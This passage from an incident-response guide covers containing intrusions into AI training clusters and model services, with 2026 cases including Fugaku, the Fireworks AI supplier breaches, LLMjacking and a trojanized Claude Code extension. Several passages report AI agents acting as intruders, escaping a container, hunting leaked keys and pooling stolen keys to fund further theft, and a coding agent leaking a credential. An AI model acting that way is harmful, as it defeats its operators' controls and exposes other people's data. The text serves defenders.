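Two national research clusters went further in 2026 and stopped all computing. Intruders entered the internal operations network of Fugaku, a supercomputer at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, through a public web page that displayed the machine's status. A maintenance contractor noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November, RIKEN confirmed the intrusion on the afternoon of the 13th, and staff stopped the machine and blocked outside access at 04:30 on the 14th, according to Jiji Press' *利用者の個人情報流出か＝理研、スパコン「富岳」など*. *Суперкомпьютер Fugaku взломали через публичную веб-страницу* (2026) reports that RIKEN ended all running and queued jobs, isolated the affected systems and replaced the administrators' keys.

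At least 28 hours therefore passed between the first sign of trouble and the cut. The intruders stole 430 private keys, 233 of which had no passphrase, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей*. The stolen keys included some for outside supercomputers and cloud services. The intruders also tried some of the stolen credentials on other systems. It is unclear whether the delay contributed to the theft, because RIKEN dates the intrusion from 10 to 13 November and the published accounts don't say what hour the keys were copied. Blocking egress on the 12th might have protected all of the keys or none of them.

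(Accounts of the timing differ. TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack* (2026) has RIKEN taking the machine offline immediately after somebody tried stolen credentials on the 13th. Jiji's version is more precise.)

In late May, users of South Africa's Lengau cluster noticed that it was performing badly. Staff suspected an intrusion, immediately shut down the compute nodes and reinstalled the affected ones, according to The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline* (2026). In early June, many researchers still couldn't run jobs or reach their stored data. ITWeb's *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed* reports that the science minister later told parliament the intruders had installed mining malware on an ageing system.

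Both cases also involve segmentation. A status page only needs to receive a few numbers from a supercomputer and does not need to open connections into the machine's operations network. RIKEN plans to revise its network layout before Fugaku returns. Lengau's owner said its business systems were unaffected because they were separate from the cluster, but the minister's remedies include better segmentation within the computing environment.

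### The order of action

Responders should usually isolate the weight and data stores first, because they can't take back a model once it has been copied. They make the stores read-only, as described earlier for a running locker, and block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations.

Egress rules on the cluster can't stop an intruder with a stolen cloud key from downloading a model out of a cloud provider's object store, because the data goes directly from the provider to the intruder's computer without crossing the owner's network. The store's own access policy has to block requests from outside that network. Responders should also watch for copies to another customer's account at the same provider, since that traffic may look internal.

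Responders first stop new jobs on the training cluster. They can then cordon suspicious nodes so that the scheduler places no more work there. Cordoning leaves existing jobs running, including any that belong to the intruder, so responders also have to block outbound traffic. Waiting for a cluster to empty by itself takes too long. Bath allowed jobs of up to a week, and Davenport notes that draining such a machine can take a week or more.

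A training job that is already running can continue after the cluster is isolated if the machines show no sign of compromise and the job doesn't need an external connection. Many jobs do need one, if only to send progress figures to a hosted dashboard, and some crash when they can't connect. Engineers should use a drill to find out which jobs crash. If the intruder has reached the training machines, the team should try to save a final checkpoint to a separate, empty store and then end the job, but it shouldn't keep the intruder connected to save that checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, abandoning the job loses at most an hour of progress.

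Administrators also restrict clusters in response to newly discovered vulnerabilities, even when nobody has found an intruder, and these restrictions can be narrow. On 1 May 2026, Hokkaido University's *Notice of Emergency Supercomputer Maintenance (May 1, 2026)* (2026) announced that login sessions and interactive jobs would end while batch jobs continued. The work took a little over two hours. A few days later, Penn State administrators responded to another flaw by disabling parts of the operating system that their cluster didn't normally use. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-05-07* (2026) reports no reboots and no interrupted work.

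Rebooting nodes in batches suits patching better than recovery from an intrusion. Preferred Computing Platform's *Maintenance Notice (July 23, 2026)* (2026) announced that at most a quarter of its nodes would reboot at a time. If an intruder is active, the other nodes can reinfect those that have just restarted. A training run that spans every node will stop when the first batch reboots anyway.

Next, responders block new versions in the model registry and pause automatic deployment, so that an altered model can't reach users unnoticed. Serving machines still need to read the current version, or an ordinary restart will take the service down. It is safer to name that version by its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, than by a label such as "latest", which an intruder could attach to a different file.

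Inference endpoints need the most judgement because outside users depend on them. An egress block has to let the endpoint's answers through, and an intruder who controls the serving machine could hide stolen data in them. If there is any sign of this, the team should load a copy of the model from storage the intruder couldn't reach, start it in a separate account with new credentials, and direct users there. The old machine should stay isolated as evidence. If there is no clean copy, the team has to close the endpoint.

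Isolating a gateway to models hosted elsewhere is not enough to contain an attack, because it stops only the traffic through that machine, and a stolen key works from anywhere. Somebody used the second account's key the day after the gateway that Arribas Lopez investigated was shut down.

### What each step breaks and who approves it

No official standard assigns these approvals for a training cluster. In the division below, the person on duty may take steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, while steps that stop other people's work need approval from someone responsible for that work. The incident commander directs the response.

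| Step | What stops working | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Block egress from the cluster | Software downloads, hosted dashboards, calls to outside models | Engineer on duty |
| Make weight and data stores read-only | Saving checkpoints, preparing data | Engineer on duty |
| Quarantine one machine | Any training run that includes it | Engineer on duty |
| Stop new jobs, freeze the control plane | Queued work, automatic scaling, moving work off failed machines | Incident commander |
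| End a running training job | Progress since the last checkpoint | Incident commander, after asking the run's owner |
| Freeze the registry and deployment | New models, including urgent fixes | Incident commander, with the head of the model team |
| Move an endpoint to a clean copy | The service, briefly, and any recent changes to it | Owner of the service |
| Close an endpoint | Everything that depends on it | Owner of the service, or an executive |
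| Shut down the cluster | All work on it, and evidence in memory | An executive named in the plan |

Bath's experience supports letting people close to the machine take the early steps. Davenport had no formal place in the IT chain of command, but he understood SSH, knew which students were using the cluster, and could approve a block in three minutes. Communication with senior management went badly. A pro-vice-chancellor first heard of the incident as a rumour a week later, and the university's chief executive was, in Davenport's words, "pretty angry". The mail system also marked the team's messages about the incident as spam, which is a good reason to collect approvals by telephone.

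Isolating an inference endpoint can affect people outside the organization that runs it. On 26 October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system detected an intrusion at about 11:30 and told staff about 40 minutes later to shut down and unplug their computers. The hospitals diverted ambulances and the clinics cancelled all of that day's appointments, as Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026) reports. They announced a return to service the same day. These systems weren't inference endpoints, but a hospital that uses a model in triage would face the same decision about whether to shut it down.

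Executives and officials may also want both a thorough investigation and a quick return to service. These goals conflict, so a plan agreed in advance has to specify which takes priority. Japan's education ministry instructed RIKEN to investigate Fugaku comprehensively and to restore it as soon as possible, according to Qazinform's *Japan suspends Fugaku supercomputer after unauthorized access, data leak feared*. The government's chief spokesman, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*, wanted security to come first "while limiting the impact on research activities".

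### What a paused run costs

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a run on 512 GPUs costs $1,536 an hour, or $36,864 for each day it is idle. A pause as long as Balena's would cost about $332,000. A month's pause, roughly the length of the closure at Karlsruhe, would cost $1.1 million. These figures exclude staff time and any product delay.

Leaving the network open also has a cost, but an uncertain one. Let *L* be the loss if the intruder copies or destroys what the cluster holds, and let *p* be the amount by which closing the network for a day lowers the probability of that loss. Closing for the day is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is more than $36,864. If *L* is $500,000, the top of Clark's range for rebuilding a model, *p* must exceed 7.4 percentage points. If the theft of a model would cost its owner $5 million, *p* must exceed 0.74 percentage points. Closing for one hour to protect that second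 model is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of theft by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

Clark's range applies only to an owner without a usable copy. For an owner with good backups, *L* depends mostly on what a competitor or criminal could do with the weights, the training data and the keys. Nobody can calculate that exactly, but the threshold for the first hours is so low that a rough estimate is enough.

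The calculation changes as the closure goes on. On the first day, *p* may be large because the intruder is probably still connected. By the ninth day, responders have replaced keys and reinstalled machines, so spending another $36,864 on staying closed buys much less protection. Bath's team reopened without knowing the flaw, in effect accepting some remaining risk because another day of closure no longer seemed worth the cost.

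The $36,864 figure also assumes that the GPUs sit idle, which isolation doesn't always require. ARCHER and LRZ kept running jobs while outside access was closed. If the 512-GPU run can continue with its egress blocked, the first day of isolation costs almost nothing in lost computing, although engineers will have to examine the checkpoints it produces. A team that has tested its training job without internet access can therefore justify blocking egress on much weaker evidence.

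### Cutting off at once or watching first

Responders have long disagreed about whether to isolate an intruder immediately. The case for cutting off at once goes like this:

1. While intruders are connected, they can copy, encrypt or spread further at any moment.
2. Some of that harm, above all the copying of weights, is permanent.
3. Isolation prevents most of the further harm, and the work it interrupts can resume later.
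4. Responders can learn what they need afterwards, from logs, snapshots and copies of memory.

The case for watching first starts from the responders' ignorance:

1. When responders discover an intrusion, they usually know about only some of the machines and accounts involved.
2. A partial cut tells the intruder that somebody has noticed.
3. A warned intruder can switch to the remaining footholds, erase evidence or start encrypting early.
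4. A period of watching would reveal those footholds, so that responders could close all of them together.
5. The harm done while they watch is smaller than the harm from an incomplete cut.

CISA accepts the second and third of these. Its ransomware guide advises responders to coordinate the isolation of systems and to talk by telephone, because intruders who notice the response may spread further or launch ransomware before the network goes down. NIST's 2012 guide also warns that malware may regularly check whether it can still reach another machine, and destroy the data on its own machine if the check fails. Making storage read-only before cutting the network protects shared volumes from this, but not a machine's local disks.

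The opposing argument's fourth premise is also weaker than it sounds. Arribas Lopez had no logs from the gateway itself and couldn't establish how the miner had started. Six years after the attack on Bath, Davenport wrote that people outside government still didn't know what the exploit was.

The speed of an attack is the strongest reason to isolate systems rather than watch the intruder first. The agent behind ENCFORGE escaped from a container in under six minutes, so a team that planned to watch it for a day would have been too late to prevent the escape. The fifth premise of the argument for watching also fails, because such an intruder can do most of the harm before anyone has finished reading the first log. But the same speed also counts against waiting for a meeting before isolating systems. The hospitals in New Mexico took about 40 minutes from detection to the order to unplug, and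 RIKEN took more than a day from the first suspicious traffic.

The first step in isolating an automated intruder has to be automatic and approved in advance. Darktrace, which sells software for this, considers a "kill switch" that cuts an AI agent off from its models a useful but blunt backstop, and recommends acting at the narrowest point that stops the threat. In a lab demonstration published in December 2026, its software detected a gateway calling a tool at an unusual time and disabled the gateway's cloud role, leaving the agent's own runtime alone. The call came from an ordinary request for a list of servers, so the demonstration also shows how a rule that acts on unusual timing can interrupt legitimate work.

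If an automatic rule blocks egress for fifteen minutes on a false alarm and the training job continues, the cluster loses almost no GPU time. If the rule ends the job, each false alarm can waste an hour of progress, or $1,536. Blocking all egress from the cluster is a better default than blocking one destination, because an intruder that adapts can try another. ENCFORGE's agent kept revising its scripts until one worked, and would presumably have tried a second address if a firewall had blocked the first.

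Once ransomware has started encrypting files, responders gain nothing by watching the attacker, whose intention is already clear, and fast ransomware may finish in minutes. Disconnecting the infected machines from storage is the urgent step, because blocking outbound traffic doesn't stop the encryption.

Watching makes most sense against a patient intruder who collects credentials, as in May 2020. Even then, responders can get most of the benefit while blocking outgoing connections. Bath's team did this when it suspected an intrusion, then studied the running cluster for another 21 hours before taking it offline. An intruder may notice the block but may not realise they have been discovered, because clusters often close for maintenance. On 30 April 2026, for example, the Institute of Science Tokyo suspended logins to its TSUBAME4 supercomputer overnight because of a vulnerability, and later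 offered compensation for affected jobs (*Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension*, 2026). Responders can't keep users uninformed for long, though, because users have to replace any keys they stored on the machine.

An owner who watches an intruder without blocking outbound connections also puts other organisations at risk. NIST warned in 2012 that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the intruder uses its systems to attack others. The intruders on Fugaku did try to log in elsewhere. Leaving the network open for observation is defensible mainly on a decoy, where the owner has made sure there is nothing worth stealing and no route to anyone else's machines.

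## Revoking stolen keys, tokens and service accounts

Isolation cuts an intruder's connections to particular machines, but an intruder who has copied a valid credential may no longer need them. A cloud provider or model registry will normally accept a key from any computer and treat the request as the owner's. In attacks that Microsoft described, AI agents searched GitHub for leaked keys and used the valid ones to enter companies' cloud accounts. One agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Blocking outbound traffic from the victim's network wouldn't have stopped the theft.

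### Revoking, rotating, expiring and narrowing

A team told to "change the keys" may do any of four things. Revoking a credential makes the system that checks it refuse it from then on. Rotating a credential means issuing a replacement, moving every program to it and then revoking the old one. Many systems allow two valid keys at once so that programs don't break during the move, but if the team forgets to revoke the old key, the thief's copy still works. A credential expires when it reaches an end date the issuer set in advance. Narrowing a credential leaves it valid but limits its use, for example to fewer files, fewer network addresses or a smaller daily budget.

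A thief may copy the key that a training job uses to read and write checkpoints. Making the key read-only stops the thief from deleting checkpoints but not from copying them. Restricting it to the cluster's own addresses blocks a thief elsewhere, but not malware inside the cluster. If the key expires at midnight, the thief can use it until then. Revoking the key stops the thief at once, but also stops the job from saving its next checkpoint.

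Deleting a leaked copy of a key does not revoke it, because the issuer's record of the key stays the same. On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, warned an xAI employee about a key in a GitHub repository. The key still worked on 30 April and gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The repository disappeared a few hours after GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. That made the key harder to find, but anyone who had already copied it could keep using it until xAI revoked it.

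Copies of keys and tokens also survive in places people forget. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* describes a Hugging Face token that the security company Wiz found in a deleted copy of a repository. The token gave access to about a thousand private models. Because of such copies, replacing a key in a program's settings isn't enough. Only the service that issued the old key can disable it, as menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out.

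A password reset can also leave OAuth tokens valid. OAuth is a standard that lets an application act on a user's account with a token instead of the password. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach*, the intruders who entered the hosting company Vercel in 2026 came through an application with OAuth access that was long-lived and didn't depend on a password.

Revoking a credential works only if the systems that accept it check whether it has been revoked. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eight certificates used to sign other certificates, all from the Indian company eMudhra, had keys so weak that anyone could calculate them. eMudhra revoked all eight within a day of the report. But Kudelski Security warned that many programs never check whether a certificate has been revoked and will go on trusting these eight until somebody updates the software. Similarly, a server may accept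 any login token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without checking with the issuer. In that case, disabling the user's account doesn't end a session that is already open.

### The credentials on these systems

| Credential | What a thief can do with it | How the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud role, the rights a cloud provider gives to a machine | Read weights and data, start GPU machines | Refuse every session that began before a chosen time |
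| Cluster service account, a program's identity in Kubernetes | Start containers or read secrets, depending on its rights | Delete the account, or the container its token is tied to |
| Registry or repository token | Download private models, replace published ones | Cancel it at the registry or code host |
| Token-signing key | Create valid logins for any user | Replace it and make every server reject the old one |
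| Model-provider key | Run paid models at the owner's expense | Cancel it at the provider |
| Key held by a supplier | Whatever the supplier could do | Cancel it in the owner's own system |

A machine with a cloud role requests temporary credentials from an internal address and gets new ones before they expire, instead of storing a permanent key. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that in August 2026 intruders were exploiting a flaw in MLflow, a common tool for tracking models, that made the server send requests to internal addresses for them. Patching MLflow stops further theft by that route, but credentials that an intruder has already copied keep working until they expire or the owner blocks the session.

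Service accounts often have rights well beyond the cluster they run in. At Chainstack, which runs blockchain servers for other companies, an intruder entered a development cluster on 26 October 2026 through a monitoring page that still had its default password. Machine credentials found there also worked in production, which the intruder reached three days later, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). A team that considered the development cluster unimportant would have revoked other keys before these.

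### The Fireworks AI breaches

The last row of the table covers keys that the owner has given to another company. Fireworks AI runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers, many of whom also give it data or access to their own storage. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder had read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which are runs that test a model, in a limited number of customer accounts. The variables contained keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) compiled a timeline from the companies' notices and found no explanation from Fireworks of how the intruder first got the credentials.

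Fireworks notified affected customers from 7 to 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. At that point, Fireworks had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. An intruder attacked the provider on 23 October and used that access the next day to reach the machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no further successful access to its customer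 platform since 25 October.

On 9 November Fireworks disclosed in a wider notice that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. "Incomplete" could mean parts of finished model files or whole checkpoints from unfinished training. The difference matters to the owner because a thief may be able to run an unfinished checkpoint but not a fragment of a file.

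A customer who had read just the October bulletin might have replaced only the keys stored for evaluation jobs. A supplier's first notice covers what investigators have found in a few days, so it can't reliably show which keys are safe. It makes more sense to revoke every credential the supplier held as soon as the first notice arrives, and to restore access later where nothing was affected.

Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials and service accounts, removed excess permissions and made it harder to create unauthorised credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*. 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that the company also stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves on some services and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Customers therefore lost some functions temporarily,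 although the models kept responding to requests.

### Uber and Notion

Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to work in. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, the intruder used Fireworks' credentials to read data there. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections. By 13 October Uber had found that the intruder had accessed personal data, according to CNA's *Uber says US drivers' license data stolen in data breach*. A warning on 6 October might have let Uber close the storage before the theft.

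The stolen data included images of driving licences and text extracted from them, which suggests Uber was using a model to read the documents. Stan (2026), in *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, counted 7,870 people in the filings of three US states, and ITPro later found at least 16,236. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers.

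Uber had alerts on the storage, but none went off. Its lawyers explained in a filing quoted by ITPro that the intruder had used valid credentials and data flows that the compromise of the supplier's system made possible. David recommends restricting each supplier's key to known networks, which is good advice in general but might not have helped here, because the requests would have passed the check if they came through Fireworks's own machines. An alert on the amount of data read, or a rule that deletes licence images once a model has processed them, would have had a better chance of limiting the loss.

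Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned of the incident from Fireworks on the evening of 2 November and at first believed that it affected only synthetic test data. The next morning Notion disconnected Fireworks and deleted all the files it kept there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked. Two days later Notion confirmed that the leaked records were transcripts of conversations with its AI from fewer than 1% of workspaces, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

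Most transcripts had no author's name or workspace number, but they contained everything users had typed, including any passwords or keys. Notion told users to replace these credentials at the services that had issued them, since deleting a transcript doesn't disable the keys in it. A company in this position should keep a protected copy of the transcripts before deleting them from the supplier's systems, because they may be the only record of which keys leaked.

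Thieves do search such text for credentials. In November 2026 Together AI, another company that runs models for customers, disclosed that an AI coding agent had published a credential for a private store of customer prompts. An automated scan caught this and somebody reversed the change, but an outsider had already copied the credential and downloaded the prompts. The outsider then searched the prompts for credentials to other services and tried five. All five were decoys that a security company had prepared, according to 一色, in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ 公開リポジトリ1122件で認証情報の漏えいが発覚した理由*.

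### Cursor: from one supplier key to a tampered extension

Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. The key gave access to records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, and some of those records still contained credentials.

The intruder used those credentials to enter online tools that Cursor's staff used, and took archived source code, support data and credentials that users had sent to the support team, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. After its monitoring detected the activity, Cursor revoked the Fireworks key, rotated the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. But the intruder already had another credential, which allowed them to publish extensions, according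 to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.

On 29 October the intruder used it to put an altered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the cache that supplies Cursor's marketplace. The copy was available for just over 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and reached at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

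The altered Claude Code extension added the intruder's login key to the user's machine and tried to open a connection the intruder could use to get in. It also sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. An analyst quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) pointed out that this gave the intruder a list of which machines were worth returning to. The remote login failed on most Macs and Windows machines because it needed administrator rights, but the planted key and the startup scripts remained even if the user removed the extension.

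David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion lies behind all three companies' losses. Cursor's own chain is clear enough, though, and it shows why a list of keys the intruder has been seen using is too short. Responders need every credential the intruder could have read. They can build the list in rounds:

- *C*₀ is the set of credentials on the systems known to be compromised.
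- *C*₁ is *C*₀ plus every credential stored anywhere that a member of *C*₀ can read.
- *C*₂ is *C*₁ plus every credential that a member of *C*₁ can read, and so on until a round adds nothing new.

For Cursor, *C*₀ was one read-only key. *C*₁ added the credentials in the session records, and *C*₂ added those in the support messages and other tools. Revoking only *C*₀ and the keys that had set off alerts would have left the intruder with the rest. The method depends on searching the stored text for secrets, and no search tool finds them all. If a store is too large to search in time, responders can ask each service for a list of its valid credentials and revoke any that the store might have contained.

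### LLMjacking

Fireworks attributed the theft to a financially motivated group that sells access to AI models. The practice is called LLMjacking, a term Sysdig introduced in 2024 for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed endpoints. It resembles cryptocurrency mining on a victim's machines, except that the thief uses a model the victim pays for per request.

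Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. They found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and up to $1 million at some organisations before the intruders lost access. Often one group steals the credentials and another pools the stolen access through a gateway called an "LLM Mixer" and sells subscriptions to it. Unlimited use of a Mixer called Jet Night cost about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. Jet Night's supplier made over 500,000 requests with stolen keys in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

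That bill comes to about $2,000 a minute. At Jet Night's rate, costs would take about 48 minutes to reach six figures, whereas TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports them doing so "in six minutes".

Wiz followed two keys stolen from a hosting platform in the same wave of attacks as the Fireworks breach. Someone tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes. The first key then received 14 to 120 requests a day, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Mass use of the second key began after seven days, with about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. The combined usage cost more than $100,000 at list prices, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Both owners had several days in which revoking the key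 would have prevented almost the whole bill.

The average request cost about 4 cents in Wiz's two cases and nearly $2 in Google's. Thieves who send long documents to expensive models can run up a large bill with few requests, so alerts on spending are more useful than alerts on request counts. Neither will catch the thieves' first test of stolen credentials. One group that Google studied used requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

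A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody is monitoring the account. After an intruder took users' model keys from the coding tool OpenCode on 16 October, Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock recommended a separate key for each project and a cap set at the model provider (Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026)). With a cap of $2,000 a day, Jet Night's supplier would have used up the budget in about a minute. The owner's application would then have stopped too, so a cap prevents a large bill but causes an outage. A cap also fails if the stolen credential can be used to raise the limit. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that in one intrusion Google described in September, the intruder requested a larger GPU quota in the victim's account.

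Attackers can also use stolen keys to steal more. Amazon found AI agents that took model keys from exposed gateways, checked them and pooled them to pay for the requests needed to find more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Revoking one key therefore helps the next victim slightly. Jet Night announced several outages, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims were revoking keys.

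### The order of revocation

A mid-sized AI company could easily have 400 credentials to replace. At three minutes each, one person would need 20 hours. The order in which that person replaces them determines what the intruder can still do during that time.

1. Work from a clean machine. Malware on an administrator's laptop can read each new password as the administrator types it. Cursor told affected users to isolate the machine and change their credentials from a trusted device, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる*.
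2. Replace token-signing keys and lock administrator accounts, because these can create other credentials. An intruder with a signing key can forge an administrator's login, and one with administrator rights may be able to read a new signing key. The team should therefore change both together, using an emergency account that depends on neither.
3. Block the creation of new credentials and remove any that the intruder has added. One intruder in Google's investigations kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get round limits on use. Another made a service account with editing rights and exported its key. Revoking only the key they came in with would have left both of them inside.
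4. Revoke credentials that can publish models or software, and those that can read weights, training data or backups. Theft of weights is permanent, and a poisoned release harms other people.
5. Revoke model-provider keys. A second person can do this in the provider's own console from the first minute, since it doesn't depend on the earlier steps.
6. Revoke the keys that suppliers hold, and warn customers whose keys the company holds. Northflank, a hosting platform hit in late October, told customers to assume that all their environment variables had leaked and to revoke everything in them. The legal duties to notify are a separate matter.
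7. Issue new secrets only when the intruder can no longer read the store that will hold them.

Issuing new keys is the easiest step to get wrong. An ordinary rotation issues the new key before it revokes the old one, so during an intrusion the attacker may steal the new key too. Pillar Security, a security company, recommended a safer order after finding flaws in n8n, a tool for automating work with AI models, that exposed every credential stored in it. It advised owners to install the fixed version first, then change the key that encrypts the credential store, and then replace the credentials themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover*). If owners can't fix a flaw quickly, they can still revoke the old credentials at once and leave the affected programs without new ones until they fix it.

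### The outage that revocation causes

Engineers have good reason to fear a mass revocation. The same key may be in a training job, a nightly backup and a three-year-old script, and nobody knows about all of them until they fail. A rushed revocation can lock out the responders or stop an inference endpoint that the intruder never touched.

Revoking a key often costs less than it seems to. If the 512-GPU run from the earlier example loses its storage key, the owner loses at most about an hour of progress, worth $1,536. A thief working at the rate of the Jet Night case spends more than that in a minute. The decision is harder for an endpoint that brings in $20,000 an hour. Half an hour without a working model-provider key loses $10,000 in revenue. In the same half hour, a thief would spend about $60,000 at the Jet Night rate, but only about $1,200 at the average rate in Wiz's two cases.

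When an outage would cost more than the likely theft, the owner can restrict the key before revoking it. Accepting the key only from the endpoint's own addresses, with a low spending cap, keeps the service running and blocks most thieves while engineers install a replacement. They then revoke the old key. Restricting the key isn't enough for signing keys or administrator accounts, or when the intruder may be on the serving machine itself.

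Short-lived credentials reduce the work of revocation much further. A program requests a token that lasts, say, one hour from an issuing service, and fetches another before it expires. To shut out a thief, the owner sets the service to stop issuing tokens to the compromised machine and to reject those it already has. Uncompromised programs keep fetching new tokens as usual, so nobody has to find and edit every script. Together AI listed short-lived credentials with limited rights among its remedies. Chainstack could already offer to replace customers' server credentials without downtime.

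A short token lifetime gives less protection against a thief who acts quickly. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. In Wiz's cases, the thieves first tested the credentials 30 minutes after the theft, by which time half of such tokens would have expired. All of them would have expired long before the mass use on the fourth and seventh days. But if an agent needed only five minutes, just one in twelve or so would have expired. An intruder who still controls the machine can also request a new token.

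Attackers can also use short-lived tokens to find permanent ones. Researchers at Token Security recovered temporary cloud credentials from the memory of a service at Zapier, an automation company, and used them to download container images. They found a token for publishing software packages in the history of one image. Zapier had issued it in November 2025, and it remained valid until the company revoked it on 16 February 2026, four days after the researchers' report (Help Net Security's *Zapier exploit chain shows how known anti-patterns compose into critical risk* (2026)). An organisation that has moved most of its programs to hourly tokens still has to search for old keys that those tokens can reach. It also has to keep the issuing service running during an attack, because every program that depends on the service will fail within an hour if it stops.

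## Finding out how far the intrusion reached

Responders can only revoke the keys they know about and rebuild the machines they suspect, and their first list of both is usually too short. They need to establish the scope of the intrusion, meaning the set of systems, identities and files that the organisation must treat as compromised. An identity is anything an intruder can act as, including staff accounts, service accounts and cloud roles. An item belongs in the scope if the intruder could have reached it, unless there is good evidence that the intruder didn't.

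### What the intruder could reach, did reach and changed

Suppose an intruder steals a processing worker's service account. The account can read twelve storage buckets and write to three of them. Nine of the twelve have complete read logs, which record that the intruder opened two of those nine. In one of the two, a digest check finds an altered file.

The intruder could reach twelve buckets, and certainly opened two of them and changed one file. For theft, the scope is five buckets: the two that the intruder opened and the three without read logs. The other seven can be ruled out if their logs are complete. For tampering, the scope is all three writable buckets until somebody has checked every file in them. Any password or key stored in the five buckets is also in scope, along with whatever it gives access to.

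How far an intruder can get depends on the network as well as on permissions. An account may have permission to read a database that a firewall blocks it from reaching. It may also have permissions that nobody meant to give it, so responders should work from the permissions in force during the attack rather than from the design documents. They should export those settings before narrowing the permissions to contain the attack.

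### What to save before wiping machines

Rebuilding a machine removes the intruder's programs and most of the evidence of what the intruder did. The table lists what to save, starting with what disappears soonest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Running malware, keys, open connections | A restart, or the program ending |
| GPU memory | Which models or miners were loaded | The program ending, or another job |
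| Running containers | Files the intruder added, environment variables | The control plane replacing the container |
| Control-plane audit logs | Who started containers, read secrets or granted rights | Automatic deletion, or an intruder with administrator rights |
| Storage access logs | Which identity read or changed which file | Automatic deletion |
| Network flow records | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | Automatic deletion |
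| Digests of deployed models | Which exact version was in service | The next deployment |

Some evidence exists only in memory. During the Hugging Face intrusion described below, the intruder ran the company's own VPN software in a mode that wrote nothing to disk and sent no logs to the vendor, according to breached.company, a site that covers security incidents. A later search of the disks would have found no sign of it.

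Evidence inside containers is easily lost because a cluster replaces them automatically when they fail. Kubernetes also deletes its event records, which cover things like starts and failures, after an hour by default. Audit and access logs usually last for weeks, so the urgent task is to turn off their automatic deletion and copy them to an account the intruder can't have reached.

Each log covers a different part of an attack. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends combining records from hosts and containers with the audit logs of the cluster and the cloud provider. Host and container records can show an intruder collecting credentials on a worker, but if the intruder then uses those credentials from somewhere else, only the audit logs will record it. Many cloud stores don't log reads of individual files unless the owner has turned on that logging, and nobody can create the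 missing records afterwards.

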